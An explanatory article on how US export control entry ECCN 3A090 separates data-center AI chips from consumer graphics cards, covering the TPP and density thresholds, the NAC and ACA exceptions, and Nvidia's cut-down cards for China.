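# How US export controls separate data-center chips from consumer chips (ECCN 3A090)

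## What does 3A090 control, and which chips does it let through?

ECCN 3A090 is the entry on the US export control list that covers advanced computing chips, which companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these rules, created the entry in October 2022 and rewrote it a year later. Since the rewrite, a chip's status has depended on its speed, its performance per square millimeter of silicon, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. Because of that last criterion, some gaming cards can go to China without a license while slower server chips cannot.

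An Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) identifies an entry on the Commerce Control List. Before shipping a product abroad, an exporter finds the entry that fits it. The entry gives the government's reasons for control, the destinations that require a license, and any license exceptions, which let exporters ship without an individual license if they meet certain conditions. For 3A090, the main reason is "regional stability", and the destinations include China and the other members of Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo.

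A chip that 3A090 does not cover usually falls under 3A991.p, a much less restrictive entry that covers any chip capable of at least 8 trillion operations per second. This entry carries only anti-terrorism controls, which do not by themselves require a license for China. Other rules may still require one, for instance if the buyer is on the Entity List, the government's list of restricted organizations.

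### From the 2022 test to the 2023 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the first version of the entry in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule's chip controls took effect on October 21 of that year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). BIS wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese military and surveillance work. It cited China's use of advanced computers for military planning, radar and signals intelligence, and its use of supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited AI models, which it expected to improve the design of such weapons and speed up military decisions.

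That version controlled a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 on a performance scale close to the present one and transferred data in and out at or above a set rate. The transfer rate, or interconnect speed, mattered because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, slowed the interconnect on its data-center chips to stay below the threshold and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University noted in its analysis of the 2023 changes that designing chips below the thresholds in this way was legal.

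BIS dropped the interconnect test in October 2023. In the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that chips outside the old limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The document is not quite consistent on this point. Answering a commenter, BIS wrote that it "retains" the transfer-rate parameter, but the revised entry has no such test, and the entry is what binds exporters. (A transfer-rate test does survive in the milder 3A991.p.)

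### How BIS measures a chip

Two numbers replaced the old pair. Total processing performance, or TPP, measures speed:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C), which make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The TPP formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each of these as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An exporter can usually calculate TPP by multiplying the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length, which is the size in bits of the larger input to the multiplication. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits gives a TPP of 4,800, as does 300 trillion at 16 bits.

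A modern chip handles several number formats, and its TPP is the highest result across them. The exporter must also use the figure "without sparsity". Some chips can skip zeros in suitably prepared data, and makers often advertise the higher rate that this allows, so a TPP calculated from the advertised rate may be too high. The formula leaves out memory and the speed of links between chips. TPP reflects a chip's maximum arithmetic rate, and real AI work often runs well below that rate.

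Performance density relates that speed to the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The applicable area is the total area of all logic dies with non-planar transistors, which CSET says typically means dies made with processes of 16 nanometers or below. According to CSET, a Commerce official clarified in November 2023 that exporters count the whole logic die, including caches, but not separate memory stacks.

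BIS added density to stop what it called a workaround, in which a buyer purchases a larger number of smaller data-center chips that together match a restricted one. CSET reads the measure as a stand-in for how advanced a chip is, since newer designs do more work in less space. In CSET's view, lowering the speed threshold alone would have restricted discontinued data-center chips and gaming chips that the government did not want to control.

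### The thresholds

The October 2023 text sorts chips into two paragraphs.

- **3A090.a**, the stronger chips: a TPP of 4,800 or more; or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more.
- **3A090.b**, a weaker band: a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800, with a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92; or a TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

3A090 covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more regardless of their density, and it covers no chips with a TPP below 1,600. Between those thresholds, coverage depends on die size, and a larger die can loosen the controls by lowering the chip's density. For example, a data-center chip with a TPP of 2,000 on a 300-square-millimeter die has a density of 6.7, which puts it in 3A090.a. On a 400-square-millimeter die, its density would be 5, which would put it in 3A090.b. On a die larger than 625 square millimeters,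 its density would be below 3.2, and 3A090 would not cover it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since amended the text around these figures. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) revised the wording of 3A090.a and added a note. Another paragraph, 3A090.c, now covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside AI processors. The most recent change, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It extends license requirements to five more countries and to data centers anywhere that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. None of the main changes listed in a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), affects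 the TPP and density thresholds or the treatment of consumer chips.

According to Morrison Foerster, the new data-center control applies above an aggregate of 12,000,000 TPP, which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips. It covers items in 3A090 and related entries, so it doesn't apply to gaming cards that fall outside 3A090.

### The consumer carve-out

Note 2 to the entry takes some chips back out, in two steps.

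The exporter first checks the chip's purpose. If the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centers, all the thresholds above apply. They apply to a chip designed for data centers even if the maker advertises it to gamers. CSET expected BIS and compliance lawyers to look for features such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and to read press releases and datasheets.

If the maker did neither, only TPP matters. A chip below 4,800 is outside 3A090. At 4,800 or more it falls under 3A090.a, but it may qualify for License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing), which lets the exporter notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before shipping to China instead of applying for a full license. License Exception ACA (Advanced Computing Authorized) covers shipments that need no notice. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2024) set out the division between the two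 exceptions.

"Consumer carve-out" is a convenient but slightly narrow name for this arrangement. Note 2 does not mention games or consumers, and a workstation card for engineers or film studios qualifies on the same terms as a gaming card. The weaker band, 3A090.b, in effect contains only data-center chips, because every chip in it that 3A090.a does not already cover has a TPP below 4,800.

A separate entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit boards, including graphics cards, that contain a 3A090.a chip. Under Note 3, however, a chip that Note 2 excludes does not bring the card or PC containing it under control. Makers can't avoid the controls by splitting a powerful product into several weak chips on one board because, according to CSET, exporters must calculate TPP and density at the highest level of integration, up to and including the board.

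### Four chips worked through

The table applies the October 2023 thresholds to four Nvidia products, with China as the destination. The inputs are approximate, widely circulated figures that neither Nvidia nor BIS has certified for classification. An error of a few percent would not change the result for any of the four.

| Chip | Market | TPP (trillion 8-bit operations per second × 8) | Performance density | Result for China |
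|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centers | 1,975 × 8 ≈ 15,800 | Irrelevant above 4,800 | In 3A090.a; full license |
| L4 | Data centers | 242.5 × 8 ≈ 1,940 | 1,940 ÷ 294 mm² ≈ 6.6 | In 3A090.a on density; full license |
| RTX 4080 | Gaming | 390 × 8 ≈ 3,120 | 3,120 ÷ 379 mm² ≈ 8.2 | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 661 × 8 ≈ 5,285 | Irrelevant above 4,800 | In 3A090.a; may use NAC |

CSET used the H100 and the RTX 4090 as examples and reached the same results. It expected BIS to deny most applications to send an H100 to China and described the notification route for the RTX 4090 as an "expedited license".

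In the two middle rows, the RTX 4080 is about 60 percent faster than the L4 by BIS's measure, and denser, but 3A090 doesn't control it because Nvidia sells it to gamers. If Nvidia had marketed it for data centers, its density of 8.2 would have put it well inside 3A090.a. The L4, a modest server card, needs a full license because its density is above 5.92 and it is marketed for data centers. If Nvidia had designed and marketed the same silicon only for desktop PCs, its TPP of 1,940 would have been far below the only threshold that would apply in that case.

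The RTX 4090 has about 2.7 times the TPP of the L4 but still gets the lighter route. Its TPP is only about 10 percent above the 4,800 threshold, so a fairly small cut in performance would take a card like it out of the entry.

### Why BIS spared consumer chips

The one direct reason BIS gave for Note 2 was to ensure that the wider parameters "do not increasingly control certain non-datacenter ICs" over time. The concern seems to be that gaming chips get faster with each generation, so a fixed floor of 1,600 would catch more of them every year. This was already a problem when the rule came out, since the RTX 4080 was at almost twice that floor.

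Elsewhere in the rule, BIS said it was targeting chips useful for training advanced AI with military applications, and that it had chosen focused controls to avoid impairing civil trade. It said notification for the faster consumer chips would let the government evaluate the national security risk before a shipment to China. CSET reads the data-center criterion as sparing advanced chips that buyers could not easily use in data centers to train large systems. That reading is plausible and fits BIS's statements, but it is CSET's inference. BIS's explanation of the revised entry offers no evidence on how gaming cards perform when used to train large systems in data centers.

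That explanation also gives no reason for setting the consumer threshold at 4,800. The number matches the performance threshold in the 2022 rule and the top threshold in 3A090.a, so BIS may simply have reused it. But the 2023 rule still changed how gaming cards were treated, because it removed the interconnect test. Slow links to other chips no longer exempted a card, and CSET counts high-performing gaming chips among those the rule newly controlled.

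The carve-out is also somewhat at odds with BIS's reason for using performance density, which was that many small chips can do the work of one large one. Five RTX 4080s have roughly the same total TPP as one H100. They would not match it in practice, because TPP ignores memory and the overhead of moving data between cards, and a defender of the rule could argue that gaming cards deserve different treatment for this reason. BIS did not make that argument when it explained Note 2. It did ask the public how to cover only the chips that raise concerns about large-scale AI training, and how "to more specifically define" a chip that is not for data centers.

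## Who decides what a chip is for, and what does the lighter route require?

ECCN 3A090 does not define "designed or marketed" for data centers. Neither does *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation behind the lighter route for faster consumer chips. BIS comes closest to a definition in the evidence it wants from exporters, a data sheet or other document showing how the maker designed and marketed the product. In its April 2024 corrections to the chip rules, BIS described this as evidence of the "intended design goal". The test is therefore about the maker's purpose, and buyers' actual use of a chip does not settle it, although that use matters elsewhere in the regulations.

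BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) phrase the question slightly differently, as whether the item is for "datacenter or consumer use". The regulation has no condition excluding workstation cards, although an exporter could read one into that wording.

"Designed" is harder to apply than "marketed" because Nvidia often uses the same die in data-center and consumer products. § 740.8 does not address shared dies. For example, the AD104 die is used in both the L4, a server card that needs a full license for China, and the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card with a TPP of roughly 2,600 that is outside 3A090. The two cards can be correctly placed in different categories only if "designed" refers to the finished product, including the board, cooling and software, and not to the die alone.

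### Who classifies a chip

The exporter decides first what a chip is for. Companies classify their own products under US export rules, usually by relying on the manufacturer's classification, and can ask BIS for a formal ruling if they are unsure. For a gaming chip with a TPP below 4,800, the exporter's decision may well be the only one, because the chip is outside 3A090, so the exporter files no notification and BIS receives no data sheet. BIS routinely sees evidence of a non-data-center purpose only for chips fast enough to need the lighter route.

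BIS can still reject the exporter's view when it answers a classification request or a notification, and it can penalize a company that ships under the wrong entry. It can also tell a company directly that a product needs a license, even if no entry on the control list would require one. The US government did this in April 2025 with the H20, a data-center chip Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2023 thresholds.

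Besides a data sheet, an exporter might offer license terms as evidence of what a chip is for. In late 2017 Nvidia amended the driver license for GeForce, its gaming brand, to prohibit data-center deployment, except for blockchain processing. A graphics card needs its driver to work properly, so a company that fills a server hall with GeForce cards and runs Nvidia's drivers on them is probably breaching the license.

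The clause is reasonable evidence that Nvidia does not market GeForce cards for data centers, but weak evidence of anything else. It restricts software, and Nvidia could delete it without changing the chips. It doesn't show that the cards work badly in data centers. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since Nvidia had little reason to prohibit a use that nobody wanted. Nvidia also had a commercial motive for the clause, because its server cards sell for much more. The clause doesn't prove how buyers in China use the cards, or that Nvidia enforces it there. § 740.8 does not mention license terms, so it is hard to know how much weight BIS would give them.

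### How a NAC notification works

Suppose a US exporter wants to sell 300 RTX 5090s to an animation studio in Shanghai. The RTX 5090 is a high-end Nvidia gaming card with a TPP of about 6,700, so it falls under 3A090.a. The exporter would take the following steps under BIS's regulation and FAQs.

1. Check the chip. NAC covers products in 3A090, 4A090 and some related entries, except data-center products that meet the 3A090.a thresholds. The RTX 5090 qualifies because Nvidia makes it for gaming PCs. A data-center chip in the weaker 3A090.b band also qualifies, so NAC is not purely a route for consumer products.
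2. Check the buyer. The exporter cannot use NAC if part 744 or part 746 of the regulations requires a license for the sale. Part 744 contains the Entity List and the controls on military and supercomputer uses, and part 746 contains embargoes and sanctions. A narrow exception covers some sales to Chinese-headquartered companies in third countries.
3. Obtain a written purchase order. Commercial samples don't need one, though they may still need a notification.
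4. File the notification in SNAP-R, BIS's online application system, at least 25 calendar days before export. It includes the card's TPP and performance density, the data sheet, the quantity and value, the parties, and the expected use. An exporter who doesn't know the density can authorize BIS to ask the chip's designer.
5. Wait for an answer. Within 25 days of registering the notification, BIS may tell the exporter to apply for a license. Otherwise its tracking system shows on the 25th day either a confirmation that the exporter can use NAC or a refusal. The clock stops during a lapse in government funding, a catastrophe, or a system failure lasting several days.
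6. Enter the confirmation number in the export filing and ship. The same notification covers later shipments of the same card to the same end user, up to the stated quantity and value, as long as each has a purchase order.

Despite the word "notified", the exporter needs a positive answer from BIS before shipping, and silence before the 25th day is not permission. BIS explains in its FAQs that officials use the wait to check for national security concerns as well as whether a product meets the technical parameters. Those concerns might arise from the type of item, the quantity, the buyer or the intended use. BIS gave the same reason for declining to publish a list of eligible chips. A card can therefore pass the test of purpose and still need a license because of the buyer or the quantity. An approval covers only the exporter who obtained it, so a second company selling the same card to the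 same studio would have to file its own notification.

The FAQs also limit each notification to one ultimate consignee and one end user, and a distributor may not be a party. BIS repeats this in its filing instructions, *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*. The animation studio could buy its 300 cards this way, but a wholesaler that wanted to stock Chinese computer shops could not, because it would be a distributor and could not name a single end user. So controlled consumer chips can be sold this way to identified businesses, but the route is close to useless for selling to consumers. A maker that wants to reach ordinary Chinese gamers has a strong reason to keep its card below 4,800 and avoid the procedure.

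### The split between NAC and ACA

The October 2023 rule created only NAC, which required notification for only some shipments. In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security split it in two. NAC now covers exports and reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) to Macau, to Country Group D:5, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there, wherever those companies are. A sale to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company can therefore require notification.

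ACA covers the same products but requires no notification. It applies to shipments to Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which are countries of national security or missile-technology concern, except where NAC's conditions apply. It also covers transfers within a single country, including China. The Shanghai studio could therefore use ACA to resell its RTX 5090s to another Chinese company without telling BIS. It would still need a purchase order, and it could not sell to a buyer for whom part 744 requires a license. BIS reviews the named buyer only when the cards enter the country and has no automatic way to learn of a resale.

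### Applying for a license instead

An exporter of a data-center chip in 3A090.a can use neither exception and must apply for a license. For exports to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) long reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. In its April 2024 corrections, by contrast, BIS called the chips eligible for NAC "less sensitive" and assigned them to case-by-case review under two of its end-use controls.

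BIS narrowed this difference in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews applications for China and Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read and write its memory. BIS named Nvidia's H200, a data-center chip, as an example of a chip that would qualify.

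The policy has no test of intended use, so controlled consumer cards fit within its limits too. The table uses approximate public specifications.

| Product | Market | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for NAC? | Within the January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 1,008 | Yes | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,700 | 1,792 | Yes | Yes |
| H200 | Data centers | 15,800 | 4,800 | No | Yes |
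| B200 | Data centers | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

A product within the limits must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers, and that total shipments to China and Macau will be no more than half of those to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. The Chinese recipient must screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so a card that went straight from an Asian factory to a Chinese buyer would not benefit.

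NAC has none of these conditions, so an exporter who can use it has no reason to apply for a license. The January policy matters for a consumer card mainly when BIS refuses a notification or the sale involves a distributor. In those cases, the exporter may be worse off than the April 2024 rule suggests. Under the January text, BIS reviews "all other applications" for China under a presumption of denial, and that paragraph makes no exception for chips that are not for data centers. If an application fits more than one policy, the January policy governs. On a plain reading, an exporter of RTX 5090s who needs a license and cannot supply the certifications faces the same presumption of denial as an exporter of B200s.

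### When BIS presumes that a chip is for data centers

BIS's January 2025 foundry rule reversed the starting assumption for companies that manufacture or package advanced logic chips, broadly those made with processes of 16 nanometers or below. These companies usually work to other firms' designs and may not know what a chip is for. According to Morrison Foerster, they must presume that such a chip belongs in 3A090.a and that its designer intended or marketed it for data centers, unless they can show otherwise. The rule followed reports that dies made by TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, were in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List.

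In an April 2026 rule, BIS (2026) summarized three ways to overcome the presumption: BIS has approved and listed the chip's designer, the designer is "authorized" because it meets criteria in a note to 3A090.a, or a packaging company that BIS has approved handles the chip. Some routes depend on the number of transistors in the finished package. The basic limit is 30 billion. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, it rises to 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, provided the package contains no high-bandwidth memory.

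A transistor count is easier to verify than a designer's intentions, but it is only a rough guide to what a chip is for. The RTX 4080, which 3A090 does not control, has about 46 billion transistors and would exceed even the 2029 limit. This doesn't affect Nvidia, because BIS included it on the original list of approved designers. The presumption applies to designers that BIS doesn't know or trust. If one of them wants a foreign factory to make a large gaming chip, the factory cannot rely only on a data sheet that describes it as one.

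The rule of November 19, 2026 made the presumption harder to overcome for designers that are neither approved nor authorized. Their remaining routes depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it was reducing the options for designers in places that need a license for advanced chips to give the government oversight of companies that use factories in third countries. If a Chinese designer cannot overcome the presumption, its chip counts as a data-center product in 3A090.a, and the factory cannot use NAC to send it to China.

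### The law since November 2026

The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had issued that rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, to create a tiered worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and control the weights (the learned parameters) of certain AI models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

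The license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies operating outside China caused confusion. BIS introduced it in November 2023, and the Diffusion Rule then moved the part covering the stronger chips to a different section. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that exporters still needed a license for these customers anywhere in the world, unless a permitted exception such as NAC or ACA was available.

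NAC, ACA and the consumer carve-out probably survive the November rule unchanged. All three predate the Diffusion Rule, so rescinding that rule gives no reason to remove them, and neither the summary of the new rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes mentions them. However, the new rule does amend part 740 of the regulations, which contains NAC and ACA, so an exporter would need to work from the amended text. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and may revise the rule again.

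The wording of ACA matters more now that BIS has added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the license requirement. None is in Country Group D:1 or D:4. If ACA still has its 2024 scope, it doesn't cover shipments to these countries, and an exporter might need a license to send RTX 5090s to a Brazilian retailer. The new requirement exempts customers with US headquarters or a US parent, subject to reporting, but that would not help most shops.

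The other major change limits remote access. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a foreign data center that it could not have bought without a license. The new control requires a license if the chip supplier has "knowledge" that a data center will exceed the 12,000,000 TPP threshold for such customers. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability.

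BIS reviews these applications case by case. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading chips across several sites, because the rule adds together data centers that share resources over a network. It also covers a data center that starts serving Chinese companies after the chips arrive. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

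This control depends on how a data center uses its chips, so a gaming label is no protection for a card that is already in 3A090. Morrison Foerster mentions no exception for consumer products. RTX 5090s should therefore count toward the total, and about 1,790 of them would reach it:

12,000,000 ÷ 6,700 ≈ 1,790 cards

NAC would probably not be available for such a sale, because the new control is in part 744 and the 2024 version of § 740.8 excludes almost every transaction that needs a license under that part.

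## How has Nvidia fitted its cards for China under the threshold?

The RTX 4090 was the first gaming card that 3A090 covered. Nvidia had been selling it for a year when BIS rewrote the entry in October 2023. The 2022 rule had not covered the card only because it lacked a high-speed link to other chips. Nvidia lost the Chinese market for the card within weeks of the rewrite. Each high-end card it has since offered in China stays just below one of the limits.

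### The RTX 4090 in autumn 2023

On October 17, the day BIS announced the new rule, Nvidia warned investors in its *Form 8-K* (2023) that the rule would require a license to export the RTX 4090 and at least six data-center products to China. Nvidia expected the requirement to begin after thirty days.

On October 23 the government told Nvidia that part of the rule applied immediately. The company's next filing listed five products, and the RTX 4090 was not among them. Overclock3D, in *RTX 4090 Unbanned* (2023), concluded from this that the card should remain available in China.

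The filing, which Overclock3D reprinted, shows that this was a misreading. The government had brought the date forward only for products with a TPP of 4,800 or more that were designed or marketed for data centers. The RTX 4090 met the TPP condition but was not designed or marketed for data centers. The L40, a server card, also dropped off the list because its TPP is only about 2,900. The original date still applied to both cards. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results*, from November 2023, includes both lists, with the RTX 4090 only on the first. Tom's Hardware gave the correct date in *Nvidia RTX 4090 Subject to China Export Restrictions Starting November 17* (2023), and exports to China stopped when the rule took effect that day.

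DIGITIMES reported that local prices had tripled on rumors of a ban, and that Chinese outlets then concluded the card could still come in because Nvidia sold it for entertainment. They were partly right. The rule does treat gaming cards differently, but a gaming card above 4,800 gains only the chance of using NAC. The same outlets noted that factories in China could no longer assemble the card without a license. Tom's Hardware expected card makers such as Asus and MSI to have to move that work to places like Taiwan. An uncontrolled card can be both sold and assembled in China without a license.

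It is less clear whether Nvidia tried NAC for the RTX 4090. In *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China*, King (2023) reported the chief financial officer's explanation that some chips needed licenses and others only advance notice. Nvidia was seeking permission while designing chips that avoided the limits. In February 2024, Nvidia wrote in its *2024 annual report* (2024) that it had received no licenses to ship the restricted products to China, and that NAC "has not resulted in approvals" for customers there. It also complained that officials reviewed requests in a closed process without clear standards.

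The wording suggests that Nvidia or its partners had filed at least one notification, but the company did not name the product. Its few eligible products were the RTX 4090, the L40, and the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card similar to the RTX 4090. So a notification for the RTX 4090 is plausible but unproven. If there was one, it had not succeeded by February 2024.

### The RTX 4090 D

By then Nvidia had a replacement, the RTX 4090 D, which it put on its Chinese website in late December 2023 and began selling the following month. The card has the same AD102 die, 24 GB of memory and peak clock speed of 2.52 GHz as the RTX 4090. Nvidia switched off 14 more of the die's blocks of processor cores, leaving 114 instead of 128, which reduced the core count from 16,384 to 14,592.

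Each block can perform 1,024 multiply-accumulate operations per clock cycle at 8 bits, which gives the TPP of both cards:

RTX 4090: 128 × 1,024 × 2.52 billion ≈ 330.3 trillion per second; 2 × 330.3 × 8 ≈ 5,285

RTX 4090 D: 114 × 1,024 × 2.52 billion ≈ 294.2 trillion per second; 2 × 294.2 × 8 ≈ 4,707

With 116 blocks, the result would still have been under the threshold, at about 4,790, so Nvidia cut little more than it had to. The company said the card runs games about 5 percent slower.

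The lower TPP would not by itself keep a server card out of 3A090. The AD102 die measures about 609 square millimeters, so the RTX 4090 D has a performance density of about 7.7 (4,707 ÷ 609), above the 5.92 that would put a data-center chip in 3A090.a. The card falls outside 3A090 both because its TPP is below 4,800 and because Nvidia sells it to gamers.

Nvidia has also made the L20, a server card for China, from the same die. It has a TPP of about 1,910 and a density of about 3.1, just under the 3.2 at which the weaker band, 3A090.b, would apply. A server card on this die has to stay below a TPP of roughly 1,950 to fall outside the entry, while a gaming card can go up to 4,800.

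### Raimondo's warning

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies against this kind of redesign a few weeks before the RTX 4090 D appeared. At a defense forum in California on December 2, 2023, she said that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular threshold in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

Nvidia maintained that it designs products to comply with the government's published rules. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that month that the company was working with the government on products within the new limits. When the RTX 4090 D came out, a spokesperson said Nvidia had consulted US officials extensively while developing it.

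Nvidia plainly redesigned the RTX 4090 D around a cut line, since its TPP is 2 percent below the threshold. BIS did not control it the next day, and it has not lowered the 4,800 threshold in the three years since. This may be partly because Raimondo's warning was about chips that enable AI. She probably meant data-center chips like the A800 and H800, and BIS had just chosen not to control gaming cards below 4,800. Later in December she also said that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, though not the most advanced ones.

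The threat was also awkward to carry out. Once BIS publishes a threshold, any manufacturer can work out how fast a legal chip may be. If the government then punishes companies for staying below it, they have little reason to trust the next one. The government did do something similar to what Raimondo had threatened when it required licenses for the H20 in April 2025, but that was 16 months later, under a different administration, and the H20 is a data-center chip.

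### The RTX 5090 D

Nvidia released the RTX 5090 and a Chinese counterpart, the RTX 5090 D, in January 2025. This time it did not change the core count. Both cards have 21,760 cores, 32 GB of memory and 1,792 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

They differ in what Nvidia advertises as "AI TOPS", which for this generation means trillions of 4-bit operations per second with sparsity. Halving the figure removes the effect of sparsity, and multiplying by four bits then gives the TPP:

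RTX 5090: 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 ≈ 6,704

RTX 5090 D: 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

The 4,800 threshold corresponds to 2,400 advertised AI TOPS, and the RTX 5090 D is 1 percent below it. Nvidia cut the card's AI performance by 29 percent without removing any graphics cores, so a buyer who only plays games loses very little. This arguably fits the purpose of the carve-out better than the RTX 4090 D, whose cuts also reduced gaming performance.

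Both cards use the GB202 die, which has an area of 750 square millimeters according to Axiom Gaming's *RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell*. The RTX 5090 D therefore has a density of about 6.3 (4,750 ÷ 750), which again would put it in 3A090.a if Nvidia sold it for data centers. A server card with this die would need a TPP below 2,400, half the limit for a gaming card, to fall outside 3A090 entirely.

### Why the RTX 5090 D V2 has less memory

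In August 2025 Nvidia released a revised card, the RTX 5090 D V2. The core count and TPP stayed the same, but memory fell from 32 GB to 24 GB and memory bandwidth from 1,792 to 1,344 gigabytes per second. The 2023 thresholds do not cover memory, so they cannot be the reason for the change.

The likely cause is the license requirement of April 2025. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), it applies to the H20 and to "any other circuits" that match the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or both combined. Read literally, this would not cover a gaming card, because the H20's memory runs at about 4,000 gigabytes per second. But the *Financial Times* reported that month that Intel had told Chinese customers about much lower limits: 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory, 1,100 for input and output, and 1,700 for the two together. The original RTX 5090 D is well over the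 memory limit, and the V2 is 4 percent under it.

This evidence is circumstantial. BIS did not publish the demand, and the H20 is the only product Nvidia names when describing it. Less memory also makes a card cheaper to build. Still, Nvidia's next two cards of this kind both have a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, a number the company is unlikely to have chosen twice unless 1,400 was a limit.

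Nvidia's description of the April license requirement contains no condition about data centers. If the requirement also covers gaming cards, a card with a TPP below 4,800 could be outside 3A090 and still need a license because its memory is too fast. The carve-out for consumer chips would then protect less than the text of 3A090 suggests.

### From gaming cards to workstation cards

The first of those two cards was the RTX 6000D, a cut-down professional card that Nvidia began delivering to Chinese customers in September 2025. It sold poorly. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, wrote in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Chinese firms were holding out for more powerful chips, which they hoped Washington would allow. Pressure from Beijing may also have hurt sales. Nvidia complained in its 2026 report that the Chinese government had discouraged customers from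 buying its data-center products, including versions designed to comply with US controls.

Nvidia also told investors in that report that it could not create a competitive product for China's data-center market that both governments would approve. About seven months later, in September 2026, it released the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card.

The new RTX PRO 5500 is close to an RTX 5090 with more memory. It uses the same GB202 die (ServerNews, *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition*, 2026) and has the same 21,760 cores (Lilly, *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, 2026). It draws up to 600 watts. It has 84 GB of memory with error correction and a bandwidth of 1,398 GB per second (中华网, *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场*, 2026). That is about 2.6 times the RTX 5090's memory, but at a lower bandwidth. In Nvidia's range, the card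 sits between the RTX PRO 5000 and the RTX PRO 6000 (TweakTown, *NVIDIA debuts RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU with 84GB of GDDR7*, 2026).

The RTX 5090 and RTX 5090 D have the same number of cores but very different TPPs, so core count alone does not determine TPP. If the RTX PRO 5500 ran at the full rate of an RTX 5090, its TPP would be about 6,700 and it would fall under 3A090.a. If Nvidia capped it as it capped the RTX 5090 D, its TPP would be about 4,750. A cap is much more likely given how Nvidia is selling the card, but this is an inference. An advertised figure below 2,400 AI TOPS would confirm it.

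The table compares the cards, using approximate published specifications.

| Card | Sales in China | TPP | Performance density | Memory | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Until November 2023 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 24 GB | 1,008 |
| RTX 4090 D | From January 2024 | 4,707 | 7.7 | 24 GB | 1,008 |
| RTX 5090 | Only with NAC or a license | 6,704 | 8.9 | 32 GB | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090 D | From January 2025 | 4,750 | 6.3 | 32 GB | 1,792 |
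| RTX 5090 D V2 | From August 2025 | 4,750 | 6.3 | 24 GB | 1,344 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | Planned for early 2027 | Below 4,800 (inferred) | Below 6.4 (inferred) | 84 GB | 1,398 |

According to Stan, Nvidia has told customers to expect early samples of the RTX PRO 5500 in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027, at about $11,400 a card for the largest Chinese buyers. Radar Digital reported in *Nvidia* (2026) that Chinese companies expected only tens of thousands of cards by early 2027.

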